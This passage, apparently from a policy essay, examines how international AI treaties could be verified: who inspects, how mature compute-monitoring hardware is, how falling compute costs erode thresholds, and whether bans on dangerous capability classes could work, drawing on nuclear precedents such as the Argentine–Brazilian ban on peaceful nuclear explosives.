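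AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that two-country treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members use inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. An institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors as well as an international body, so a laboratory in India would have to show its code to both the United States and China.

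Much of the equipment observers would want is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are usable now. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who cheats. The methods treaties most need are among the least mature: chips that count their own operations, and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the counters would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take four more years.

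If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three to six a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²⁴ in five and a half years. By the time the counters are ready, the limit they were meant to enforce could have little effect.

People can do some of the work in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could reliably control the chips they know about by keeping them in monitored buildings, with inspectors, cameras and meters on the power and network cables. Inspectors would repeat some of the declared work to check it, and the operator would switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. This judgement covers only the engineering, not law, trade secrets or sovereignty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding monitoring devices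 and a jointly checked data centre that could analyse their results without revealing secrets. Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the chemical weapons treaty lets a member demand a challenge inspection of another member it suspects, but that none has ever taken place.

Even with good equipment, inspectors would struggle to tell tools from agents. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. Slow cables between chips, for example, can make large-scale training impractical while still letting a model run. But a coding assistant and a coding agent both involve running a model, so an observer would probably have to read customers' traffic to tell them apart, which companies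 and their customers would resist. A treaty can more realistically have observers monitor training and leave the distinction between assistants and agents to national regulators who can inspect the product.

Governments have only begun to discuss this. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

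### Ban the class when no test can divide it

Argentina and Brazil gave up PNEs in 1991 for as long as nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems above some level of ability, if no test can show which of them are safe. It is arguably stronger for AI, because nobody can recall a model after its weights have spread. Other governments had more than a decade to respond between India's first explosion and its building of an arsenal, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone built the first one.

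Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose would mean giving up useful abilities and the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept all this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as an ordinary technology will find this trade absurd. The governments that banned PNEs never had to settle a disagreement this large.

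How much useful work a ban would prevent depends heavily on how broadly governments define what is banned. A ban on software that designs nerve agents would inconvenience some toxicologists. A ban on all AI agents would prevent far more useful work than harm, and some of the harm would continue because customers can build simple agents themselves. So a complete ban makes most sense for abilities with few honest uses, or for systems so dangerous that even one mistake would be unacceptable. The two sides disagree about which systems belong in the second group.

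A ban of this kind also needs a way to end. The Argentine and Brazilian clause is a better model than the test ban treaty because it states what would reopen the question. Scher and colleagues suggest ending their halt once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and experts agree that the methods work. Those conditions are looser, and governments could argue over them for a long time, but nobody can yet specify a measurement for AI comparable to a neutron count.

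To last, limits on AI would need to bind the most powerful countries too, as the 1996 test ban was meant to. According to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. The MIRI draft would bind the United States and China, but their power to veto exceptions would still set them apart from other countries. A country that wanted an exception for its own medical research would need the consent of both, even though they would be its main competitors.
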